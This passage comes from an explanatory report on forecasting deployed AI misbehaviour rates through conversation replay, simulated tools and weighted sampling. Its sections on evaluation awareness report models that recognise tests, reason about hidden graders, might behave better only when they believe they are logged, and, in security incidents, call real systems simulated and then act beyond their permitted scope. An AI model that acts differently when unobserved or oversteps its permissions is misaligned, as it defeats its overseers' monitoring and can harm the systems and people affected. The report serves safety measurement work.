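The prefixes for the GPT-5.4 forecast came from conversations between 11 December 2025 and 31 January 2026, a period that includes the winter holidays. The outcomes came from mid-March, at least 40 days later. Williams and colleagues note that the mix of conversations can change over such a gap because of new applications, world events, new tools and connections to other services, seasonal habits, and privacy updates that alter which data OpenAI may replay. None of these consistently raises or lowers incident rates. An election might increase requests for extremist material, and the end of a school term might reduce requests for help with essays, which would change the denominator of the rate even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

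The researchers compared misbehaviour rates across the weeks of a single deployment to see how much the rates change when the model stays the same. In the median category, rates varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, the change between models was larger, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model. The researchers left GPT-5.4 out of the comparison because its data covered too little of its deployment.

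If the median result holds, even a replay that reproduced January's conversations perfectly could miss March's rate by more than the difference between the two models' rates. It would also mean that some apparent differences between models are differences between weeks.

The researchers acknowledge that some of the week-to-week variation may reflect changes to the product instead of changes in what people asked, because OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments while each model was in use. Some of the variation must also be due to chance. If the weekly rates came from the study's main samples, an average week of GPT-5 use supplied only about 14,000 conversations. A misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear once or twice in such a week, and its measured rate could easily double the next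 week by chance. The researchers dropped weeks with unusually small samples from the comparison, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Forecasters must choose between a long sampling window, which averages over seasons and unusual events, and a short recent one, which should be closer to the new model's usage. Williams and colleagues used long windows and later concluded that recent data might have been better. The confounding weakens that conclusion, but using recent data is still sensible for a forecast that covers only the first few weeks after release.

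In a more extreme case, Sheahan and Carroll replayed chats from 2023 and 2024 with recent models. Their predictions were worst where use had changed most. In six categories connected to agentic work, where a model carries out a task in many steps with tools, the raw multiplicative errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme errors probably account for most of that gap, since the average error across all the misalignment categories was 3.6×. The old chats also contained very little tool use, so their age only partly explains the larger errors.

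### Separating changed use from a faulty replay

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues could replay its own conversations as well as those of GPT-5.2. This allowed them to split the forecast error into two parts by making three comparisons:

1. GPT-5.4 replayed on its own prefixes, against its real rate. The conversations come from the same deployment, so the difference measures how far the replay environment departs from the real product.
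2. GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's prefixes, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own. The model and the environment are the same, so the difference comes from the prefixes.
3. GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's prefixes, against its real rate. This is the full forecast error.

With $X$ as the new model and $Y$ as the old one, the three are related by

$$\underbrace{\frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X)}}_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{\frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X \to X)}}_{\text{prefixes}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r_c(X \to X)}{r_c(X)}}_{\text{environment}}.$$

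The two parts of the error can partly cancel. If the environment halves the forecast rate and the old prefixes multiply it by 1.5, the forecast will be about 1.3× too low, which makes the method look more accurate than either part alone would. Separating the two parts also requires the new model's own conversations, so it can explain a forecast error but can't prevent one.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. The worst was for calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 turns but occurred at 35.2, a 21× miss. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×. The prefixes can account for no more than 2.5× of the 21×, so the environment alone must have suppressed calculator hacking by at least 8×. Even on GPT-5.4's own conversations, the replay would have produced the behaviour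 no more than about four times per 100,000 turns.

The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. That explanation would fit calculator hacking, which can appear only if the model has its browser tool and uses it as it normally would.

The published rates for GPT-5.2 suggest that the environment is not always the main problem. This is discouraging, because engineers can repair an environment more easily than they can predict what users will want. The rates include replays of GPT-5.2 on its own prefixes and on GPT-5.1's, so the same split is possible for nine content categories. The table shows five of them, with rates per 100,000 turns and errors calculated from those rates.

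| Category | Replay on GPT-5.1 prefixes | Replay on own prefixes | Realised rate | Error from prefixes | Error from environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 | 4.2× too low | 1.1× too high |
| Self-harm | 1.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 4.8× too low | 1.2× too high |
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 | 2.7× too low | 1.1× too high |
| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 1.9× too high | 1.2× too low |
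| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 | 1.3× too low | 1.5× too low |

In seven of the nine categories, the prefixes contributed more error than the environment. The self-harm figures come from very few replies, and a change to the pipeline between the two replays could explain part of the gap. The table also omits the tool-related categories where GPT-5.4's largest forecasting error occurred. Still, the 2.5× limit describes one release, and a developer who perfected the environment should not expect the same limit to hold for the next release.

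Whether an unrealistic environment raises or lowers the estimate also depends on the category. Across the nine content categories and three earlier models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), replaying a model on its own conversations gave a rate below the real one in 13 cases, above it in 13 and equal to it in one. The harassment rate was too low for all three models. For behaviours that involve tools, an unrealistic environment seems more likely to produce an underestimate, because the model has fewer opportunities to misuse tools that are missing or behave differently. The calculator-hacking result is the clearest example, but it is weak evidence on its own.

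"Error from prefixes" covers more than a change in users' requests, because the prefixes also contain GPT-5.1's replies. A model may be more likely to go along with a violent request if an earlier reply went along with one, and the split cannot separate this effect from a change in the requests.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used for real. It matters for forecasting because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will misbehave less often in the test than after release.

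Williams and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify each finished conversation as real use or an evaluation. They used another model to search GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Finally, they searched for "metagaming", which OpenAI defined in a March 2026 post as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, such as how a hidden grader might score the answer.

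| Sign of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the conversation as an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The classifier's reasoning suggests it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Replayed prefixes lack most of these clues.

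OpenAI suggests that models cannot distinguish replayed conversations from real ones, but the figures don't quite establish this. A classifier that labels 5% of each set as tests might still be able to pick out the replay if it saw a real and a replayed conversation side by side. The experiment also used GPT-5.2's own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model would see earlier replies in another model's style, which could help it recognize the replay.

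The coding replays for GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring. In a sample of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's reasoning and 2.8% of the reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Metagaming, however, was almost equally common in replayed and real traffic. Because the original traffic came from several models, OpenAI gives more weight to a direct realism test than to this comparison. The mix of models could explain some of the twelvefold gap between Astra and the original traffic, but probably not all of it.

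If awareness were spread evenly across tasks and stopped all misbehaviour wherever it occurred, it would lower the estimated rate by less than a tenth. But severe actions were extremely rare. OpenAI counted 34 for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra showed signs of awareness in about 5,200 tasks, and if those were disproportionately the risky ones, awareness could have suppressed many more severe actions than the 34 counted. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% in the full sample. This is good evidence that openly stated awareness did not produce Astra's advantage, but it leaves the absolute rate uncertain and can't detect suspicion that the model never wrote down.

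Evaluation awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. OpenAI notes that a model may be careless because it mistakes a real environment for a toy one. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks and reported that the model often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but that it was unclear how far this influenced its attacks on forbidden targets. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then acted outside their permitted scope. A test can overstate misbehaviour in real use if the model attacks only when it correctly judges the target to be fake, but the result may be about right if the model also mistakes real targets for fake ones.

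The concern about oversight also applies to the excluded traffic. In the March post, OpenAI describes how a model that behaves well because it believes it is monitored might act differently where data retention is sensitive, assuming that nobody would log its actions. A sample limited to conversations that OpenAI may store and study would then show better behaviour than the excluded traffic. OpenAI had no evidence of this happening. After manual review, it confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and the model did not show awareness that it was in real use in any of those cases.

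### Simulating tools for coding agents

Realistic environments are much harder to build for coding agents. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, run programs or contact other services, and each result depends on the state of systems outside the conversation. Those systems will have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems might also cause the harm being forecast.

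Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools. When the candidate model issues a command, the simulator writes a plausible result and the candidate continues from it. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, with GPT-5.4 as both the original model and the simulator, and GPT-5.5 as the candidate.

Without more information, a simulator has to make up the contents of a codebase it has never seen, so the researchers gave it four aids. It could read the original conversation and reuse the recorded result whenever the new model made the same tool call. It could run commands in an isolated container that held a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could also search a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and it had read-only access to some network services.

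In a test of realism, a separate GPT-5.4 was given the shared beginning of a task followed by two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked to identify the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of cases without the four aids and in 49.5% with all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid appeared to help by itself, and their benefits added up.

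The test shows that one particular judge could not tell the endings apart. The team had improved the judge's instructions alongside the simulator's over eight rounds, which makes it a stricter test than a judge with a fixed prompt. But the judge and the simulator were the same underlying model, so the judge may miss the simulator's flaws. A realistic-looking simulation could also produce the wrong misbehaviour rates. OpenAI checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, and reports that the rates of misaligned behaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". This is easier than forecasting, because a model replaying its own task will often make the same tool calls, and the simulator can copy the recorded answers.

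If a new model takes a different approach from the one in the original conversation, that conversation is less useful. This might explain why the simulated endings for GPT-6 Astra passed as real in 42.6% of comparisons, down from 49.5% for GPT-5.5. But the judge also changed, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the new judge may have been better at telling simulated endings from real ones.

Simulated tools can distort the misbehaviour rate in either direction. According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead to misalignment, so a simulator whose commands always work would understate the rate. Giving the simulator the original conversation helps because it can then reproduce a service outage or a dropped connection. A simulator that contradicts itself could overstate the rate by creating problems that the model would never meet in real use.

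### What one new reply leaves out

Replay changes only the last reply, so it cannot show where the new model would have taken the conversation. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI uses tests in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes and a grader checks every reply. OpenAI finds that these tests can expose problems that emerge only over long exchanges. But the simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates cannot serve as forecasts.

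Replaying conversations that contain the old model's replies probably understates how much the new model's behavior differs from the old one's. If the new model is more willing to encourage emotional dependence, each reply that does so in real use would make another more likely, but in the replay the earlier replies come from a more cautious model. If the new model is safer, the replay has it continue conversations that the old model's replies had already made worse.

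The published results fit this pattern. In the nine content categories that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the real rate changed by at least 1.5× in 13 cases across the three forecasts. In ten of them, the forecast fell between the old model's rate and the new one's, getting the direction right but underestimating the change. For hateful content, for example, the rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the forecast was 25.1. Selecting cases by the size of the real change exaggerates this tendency, because some pass the threshold partly by chance. A change in users' requests would also produce it, since old prefixes can't contain the new requests. Whatever the cause, a developer whose forecast shows a rise should allow for a larger one.

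Simulating several turns did not improve the forecasts, which suggests that inherited replies have little effect in most categories. The effect may be larger where misbehaviour builds up slowly. Emotional reliance occurred three times as often with GPT-5.4 as forecast from the replay, but the prefixes can explain at most a factor of 2.5, so the environment must account for some of the error.

People also adapt to a new model over weeks. They may trust a more capable one with longer tasks, check its work less or bring it problems its predecessor could not handle. The effect on the rate is uncertain. Harder tasks create more opportunities for false claims of success, but a better model may fail less often on the easier requests that still make up most of its use. The check on GPT-5.4 covered only days 7 to 21 after release, which excludes users' experiments in the first week and any habits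 that took longer to form.

Attackers adapt more deliberately, and the direction of the resulting forecast error is clearer. Old conversations contain prompts that people refined against the old model. The developer may have trained the new model to resist those prompts, in which case replaying them will show a low success rate. After release, attackers look for prompts that work on the new model and reuse them, but the old logs contain none of these prompts. The replay will therefore tend to underestimate successful misuse, and the gap will grow as attackers learn.

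OpenAI's tests for the Astra card show that an attack's success can depend on which model it was written for. One test used a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says it expected because of how the prompts were made. A comparison on such prompts favours the newest model. To reduce this bias, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, and it ran a separate test in which attackers could adjust their approach after each reply. Astra also improved on its predecessors in that test, so its advantage does not come only from prompts written for older models. OpenAI also continues to monitor these categories and adjust its safeguards after release, which lowers the realised rate and can make an earlier forecast look too high.

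New tools are the hardest problem because old prefixes may not exercise them at all. If last month's users couldn't ask an assistant to watch their inbox overnight, replaying that month's usage won't show how often the assistant sends an email it shouldn't have. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The replay for that card had used historical Codex tasks, which provide little evidence about an agent that works continuously without a fresh request each time. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method still works after such a step change in what a model can do. A developer can write test prompts for the new tool but has to guess how people will use it, and a wrong guess makes the failure rate on those prompts a poor forecast.

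## Correcting for samples chosen because they look risky

In most conversations in a uniform sample of ordinary use, nothing went wrong. If 61 conversations in every 100,000 contain an incident, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random will find about six. Human review is slow and expensive, so safety teams often read a targeted sample instead, which consists of conversations chosen because they seem more likely to contain incidents. For example, a classifier may have flagged them or a user may have complained.

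Targeting prompts that look risky is a good way to find failures. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answer 5,694 safety-test prompts five times each. They then ranked the prompts that had not yet produced a failure by how likely each seemed to produce one. In a second round of 150 answers per prompt, 40.8% of the riskiest-looking tenth failed at least once, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts that had passed the first round. Using 40.8% as the general rate would therefore overstate it by a factor of about 2.5. Broadwater and Broadwater use their scores only to set priorities.

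Their results also show that finding failures and estimating a rate are largely separate tasks. The second round doubled the number of prompts known to fail, from 771 to 1,554, but the share of unsafe answers rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

To turn a targeted sample into a rate, an analyst needs to know each reviewed conversation's inclusion probability, which is the chance it had of entering the sample. A conversation with a 1-in-10 chance stands for ten conversations, and one with a 1-in-110 chance stands for 110. Let $N$ be the number of conversations in the use of interest, $S$ the sample, and $\pi_i$ the inclusion probability of conversation $i$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if that conversation contains an incident and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated rate is

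$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952. To see why it works, let $I_i$ be 1 if conversation $i$ enters the sample and 0 otherwise. Over repeated samples $I_i$ averages $\pi_i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}[I_i]\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = r.$$

The inclusion probabilities cancel whatever their values, as long as none is zero. A team can therefore skew its sample heavily and still get the right answer on average, although any single estimate may be far off.

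In practice, teams often sort conversations into groups, called strata, and sample at random within each one. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ conversations, and the team reviews $n_h$ of them and finds $k_h$ incidents, every conversation in that stratum has an inclusion probability of $n_h/N_h$. The estimator becomes

$$\hat r = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N} \cdot \frac{k_h}{n_h},$$

which is the average of the strata's own rates, weighted by their share of use.

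Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, and a team reviews 1,000 of the flagged ones and 9,000 of the rest.

| Stratum | Conversations | Reviewed | Incidents found | Weight | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 9,000 | 1 | 110 | 110 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 51 | | 610 |

The weighted estimate is 61 incidents per 100,000 conversations. The raw share, 51 out of 10,000, would give 510 per 100,000, more than eight times as high. Counting only the flagged stratum gives 50 per 100,000, which happens to be close but assumes the classifier missed nothing.

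The single unflagged incident accounts for 110 of the estimated 610 incidents. If the reviewers had not drawn it, the estimated rate would have been 50 per 100,000, and if they had drawn a second one, it would have been 72. An exact 95% interval for the unflagged stratum runs from about 3 incidents to about 613, so even if the flagged total were known to be exactly 500, the overall rate could be anywhere from 50 to 111 per 100,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged traffic, which made up nine-tenths of what the team read.

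Stratifying still reduced the standard error of the combined estimate to about 13 per 100,000, compared with about 25 for a uniform sample of the same size. A uniform sample would need about 36,000 reviews to be as precise.

### Dividing the reviews between strata

Let $\sigma_h$ be the standard deviation of the outcomes in stratum $h$, which for a yes-or-no outcome with rate $p_h$ is $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. As long as the team reviews only a small part of each stratum, the variance of the estimate is close to

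$$\sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2 \frac{\sigma_h^2}{n_h}.$$

One more review in stratum $h$ lowers this by about $N_h^2\sigma_h^2/(N^2n_h^2)$. The best division makes an extra review equally valuable in every stratum, because otherwise the team could gain by moving one. That condition gives

$$n_h \propto N_h\,\sigma_h,$$

which statisticians call Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. A stratum should get more reviews if it is larger or if its outcomes vary more.

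In the worked example, Neyman allocation would assign about 1,700 reviews to flagged conversations and 8,300 to the rest, and would lower the standard error by only 3%. A bad allocation can raise it by much more. If the team had reviewed 9,000 flagged conversations and 1,000 unflagged ones, it would have found about 450 incidents instead of 51, but the standard error would have risen to about 33 per 100,000, which is worse than with uniform sampling.

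The allocation depends on $\sigma_h$, which depends on the incident rates the team is trying to estimate. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI capabilities, describes one solution, which is to use part of the budget for a pilot sample, estimate the spread from it, and divide the remaining budget using that estimate. This is risky when incidents are rare. If one unflagged conversation in 9,000 contains an incident, a pilot sample of 500 unflagged conversations has a 95% chance of finding none. The estimated spread is then zero, and the formula assigns no further reviews to unflagged conversations, which make up 99% of the traffic.

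Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, guarded against this by adding a constant to the estimated spread. To estimate a large model's score on a benchmark without grading every answer, they had a smaller model answer each question ten times and sorted the questions into five strata by how much those answers differed in meaning. They used the smaller model's consistency within each stratum as a proxy for the unknown spread of the larger model's results. On average, the method matched the precision of uniform sampling with 22.9% fewer graded answers.

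Their constant is 0.75, and the spread of a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 0.5, so no stratum can receive more than about 1.7 times as many reviews, relative to its size, as another. This caution makes sense on benchmarks, where models fail often. With rare incidents, it would lose most of the benefit. In the worked example, only about 130 of the 10,000 reviews would go to flagged conversations.

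### Rates that platforms publish

For years, social media companies have published estimates, based on stratified samples, of how often people view rule-breaking posts and videos. Estimating how often an AI system misbehaves is the same statistical problem.

YouTube's measure is the Violative View Rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the proportion of video views that break the site's guidelines, excluding spam. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google commissioned and paid for, describes the sampling. YouTube sorts views into four strata by a classifier's risk score and puts videos without a score into a fifth. People review thousands of sampled views each day, and YouTube adjusts the allocation daily using violation rates from the previous 90 days. Barnett illustrates this with invented traffic and 4,000 reviews:

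| Stratum | Share of views | Violation rate | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

Neyman allocation sets the number of reviews in each stratum. The estimated overall rate is 0.20%, with a standard error of 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a uniform sample. Splitting the four scored strata into eight would lower the standard error only to 0.052, so Barnett accepts YouTube's choice of five strata in all.

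One day's estimate is still rough, but averaging 91 days gives a 95% margin of about 0.011 percentage points. This is close to the margins of 0.010 to 0.015 points that YouTube reported from the start of 2020 to early 2021, when its quarterly rates were between 0.17% and 0.20%. Barnett puts the rate at about 0.01% in his conclusion, where he seems to have confused it with the margin. He had no access to YouTube's data or code, so his endorsement covers only the design, not how YouTube carried it out.

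Meta also samples more heavily where it expects violations and publishes each rate as a 95% range. For violations too rare to estimate precisely, it gives only an upper limit. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), views of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of all views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Views of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, and Meta attributes this rise to real-world events.

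These published ranges are narrow, but they cover only chance error in the measurements. A December forecast that both rates would stay the same would have been wrong by factors of about 1.4 and 1.3, far outside the ranges.

A published rate can also change because its definition or measurement method changes. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight rise in the Violative View Rate in 2025 to stricter rules on gambling content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that the company will use AI tools to help measure prevalence in its next reports. That could make the new figures impossible to compare with earlier ones, as OpenAI's new replay pipeline did between system cards.

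### When the weights fail

Weighting cannot correct for conversations that had no chance of being selected. If the team in the worked example had reviewed only flagged conversations, it could not have detected the other 110 estimated incidents from its data. Meta's figures have a similar gap. They cover the parts of its services that account for more than 90% of views, but leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram.

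Pinterest avoids such gaps among the posts it samples by setting a minimum. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each post a sampling weight of

$$w = C\,(s^{\gamma} + \epsilon),$$

where $C$ is the number of views that day, $s$ is a classifier's risk score and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the score counts. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every post's chance above zero. A post too new to have a score receives the day's median. In production, with $\gamma = 1$, the samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as samples weighted by views alone.

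An inaccurate classifier makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the weights depend on the scores Pinterest used, whether or not those scores were right. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the classifier in a simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the rate, but the confidence interval became 27% wider with moderate degradation and 63% wider with severe.

Relying too heavily on the scores creates a different problem by producing extreme weights. A violating post with a low score has a tiny chance of selection, and if it is selected, its weight can dominate the estimate. In the simulation, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. But at $\gamma = 4$ the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$. Liu and colleagues had the same problem when they gave each benchmark question its own selection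 probability. The smaller model was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the larger one, so those questions had little chance of selection and received huge weights. This approach did not beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks, so they turned to strata.

Analysts often check for extreme weights by calculating Kish's effective sample size, $(\sum a_i)^2/\sum a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is the weight of item $i$. It is useful for this but is a poor measure of precision. In the worked example it is about 9,200, fewer than the 10,000 conversations reviewed, although the design is as precise as a uniform sample of 36,000. The formula uses only the weights, so it misses the precision gained by sampling more heavily where incidents were common. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violating posts in each sample.

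The weights are also useless if nobody knows the inclusion probabilities. A queue of user complaints has this problem because a conversation's chance of entering it depends on who bothers to complain. If people report one incident in 50, each report stands for 50 incidents, but if they report one in 500, the same queue implies ten times as many. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement formally for a method that lets a developer test on a different mix of tasks from the one users will bring. The developer must know how much more likely each task is in real use than in the test, and that ratio must have an upper limit.

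Sometimes an analyst can approximate the selection probabilities after the fact. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined security vulnerabilities in "skills", add-on packages for AI agents. The study deliberately oversampled packages that contain scripts, which made up 40% of the sample but only 11.5% of the 31,132 packages available. Weighting the sample to correct for this reduced the estimated share of packages with a vulnerability from 38.7% to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automated scan found in the full collection. Each weight was the product of two factors, one for which of two websites the package came from and one for whether it had scripts. This method is exact only if scripts are equally common on both websites, so the close agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck.

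### Why a larger sample doesn't help

It is tempting to think that an enormous sample makes up for not knowing how it arose. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed why it doesn't. For any sample of $n$ conversations out of $N$, however anyone chose them, the error of the unweighted sample rate is exactly

$$\hat r_{\text{raw}} - r = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma.$$

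Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome over all $N$ conversations, and $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and containing an incident. Random selection keeps $\rho$ close to zero, typically within about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Other kinds of selection may not keep it close to zero, and collecting more data in the same way does not necessarily reduce it.

Suppose the million conversations contain 610 incidents, and users agree to share half of all conversations but only a third of those with an incident. The shared half-million will contain about 203 incidents, a rate of 41 per 100,000 instead of the true 61. The correlation between sharing a conversation and its containing an incident is only about −0.008, which would look negligible in most contexts, but the error is as large as that typically expected from a random sample of about 15,000 conversations.

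The large sample also makes the analyst overconfident. A standard 95% interval calculated from 203 incidents in 500,000 conversations runs from about 35 to 46 per 100,000, which excludes the true rate. A larger sample selected in the same way would give a narrower interval around the same wrong rate. In Meng's example from the 2016 US presidential election, a correlation of about −0.005 made an estimate from 2.3 million voters' answers no more accurate than one from 400 voters chosen at random.

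### Calibrating a skewed test against past releases

When weights are unavailable, an analyst can learn from past data how a skewed measurement relates to the real rate. Pinterest does this for product experiments, where labelling a new sample for every version would cost too much. As described in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026), Pinterest groups content by classifier score and measures the rate in each group once, from a labelled sample. For each new experiment, the analyst counts the views in each group and multiplies them by the measured rates. This works as long as content with a given score remains about as likely to have the measured attribute as when the sample was labelled.

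Williams and colleagues tried a rougher calibration with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI uses to test nine of the twenty categories. OpenAI selected these prompts from real conversations because they had made earlier models misbehave, so there are no known inclusion probabilities to divide by.

The raw scores are much higher than the real rates. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 16.9% of the violence prompts and 6.7% of the sexual-content prompts. In real use, disallowed violent content occurred in 13.7 per 100,000 turns and disallowed sexual content in 110.2. The test score was about 1,200 times the real rate for violence and 60 times for sexual content, and ranking the two categories by test score gives the wrong order.

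Since no single factor converts scores into rates, the researchers fitted a separate line for each of the nine categories. If $x_c$ is a model's failure rate on the Challenging Prompts for category $c$ and $q_c$ is its realised rate in use, the line is

$$\log q_c = \alpha_c \log x_c + \beta_c.$$

Doubling the score doubles the forecast when the slope $\alpha_c$ is 1, and multiplies it by about 1.4 when the slope is 0.5. The researchers estimated both parameters from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's score to forecast its rate.

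Three points are very few for fitting a line with two parameters. In the sexual-content category, the earlier models that did worse on the test happened to do better in real use, and refitting the published figures gives a slope of about −1. GPT-5.4 did worse on the test than GPT-5.2, so the fit predicted that the real rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, but it rose to 110.2. A developer who ignored the fit and assumed that a worse score meant more misbehaviour would have predicted the direction correctly.

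This simpler reading of the scores did not do very well overall, though. In the 13 cases across three releases where a real rate changed by at least 1.5×, comparing scores between successive models gave the right direction 7 times, while replay gave it 12 times. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where none of the four models gave an unsafe reply to any test prompt. The test therefore showed no change each time, even as the real rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000.

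Ties are a serious problem for a safety team, because a test that the model always passes can't predict a rise in bad behavior from almost never to occasionally. They could still be counted as missing forecasts instead of wrong ones. Without them, the Challenging Prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and replay in 9 of the same 10. The two methods disagreed only twice, both times about violent wrongdoing, so this is weak evidence that replay is better when the test doesn't tie.

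Replay was more accurate for the rates themselves in six of the nine categories. The table shows five of them, with rates per 100,000 turns and errors calculated from the published figures.

| Category | Realised rate for GPT-5.4 | Replay forecast | Challenging Prompts forecast | Error of replay | Error of Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 1.7× | 1.3× |
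| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 1.1× | 16× |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 1.2× | 2.0× |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 1.6× | 2.1× |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 3.5× | over 30× |

The fit did better on harassment, where both methods forecast too low a rate. Replay did far better on non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 had no failures on those prompts, while its predecessors scored between 7.7% and 16.3%, so the forecast required extending the fitted line far below any score used to fit it. The fit had no useful data for extremism, because every failure count was zero and the smoothed scores could differ only because the models answered different numbers of prompts.

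The registered test of whether replay beats the fit gave $p = 0.047$, which would normally count as significant. Williams and colleagues say it should not be treated as confirmatory, because they found and corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The correction weakened the result for their own method, replay, which had been ahead in eight categories with $p = 0.006$ before it. Nearly all of replay's remaining advantage comes from three categories (sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism), and in each the fit failed for a reason one could have spotted before release.

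The fit was also an easy baseline to beat. Its log-likelihood per 100,000 turns, summed over the nine categories, was about 55 lower than replay's, while the previous-rate forecast's was only about 3 lower. A developer without replay would therefore have done much better to reuse the old rates than to calibrate the test scores. More releases would give each line more data points, but only if the prompts and graders stay the same. OpenAI had already had to recompute GPT-5's scores because its graders had changed.

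A skewed sample doesn't need this calibration if each conversation's chance of selection is known. Williams and colleagues suggest, as future work, using stratified sampling to choose conversations for replay, drawing more from the strata where misbehaviour seems more likely, and then correcting for the skew. OpenAI would know the selection chances because it would set them itself.

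## Estimates from public chats, social media and incident reports

Usually only the people who drew a sample know each conversation's chance of selection. Outside researchers mostly work with public material such as chats that people agreed to publish, screenshots on social media, or news stories that an editor has turned into database entries, and nobody knows the selection probabilities for these. The more filters the material passes through, the less it resembles ordinary use. For example, a failure reaches a news-based incident database only if somebody noticed it, talked about it and caught a journalist's attention.

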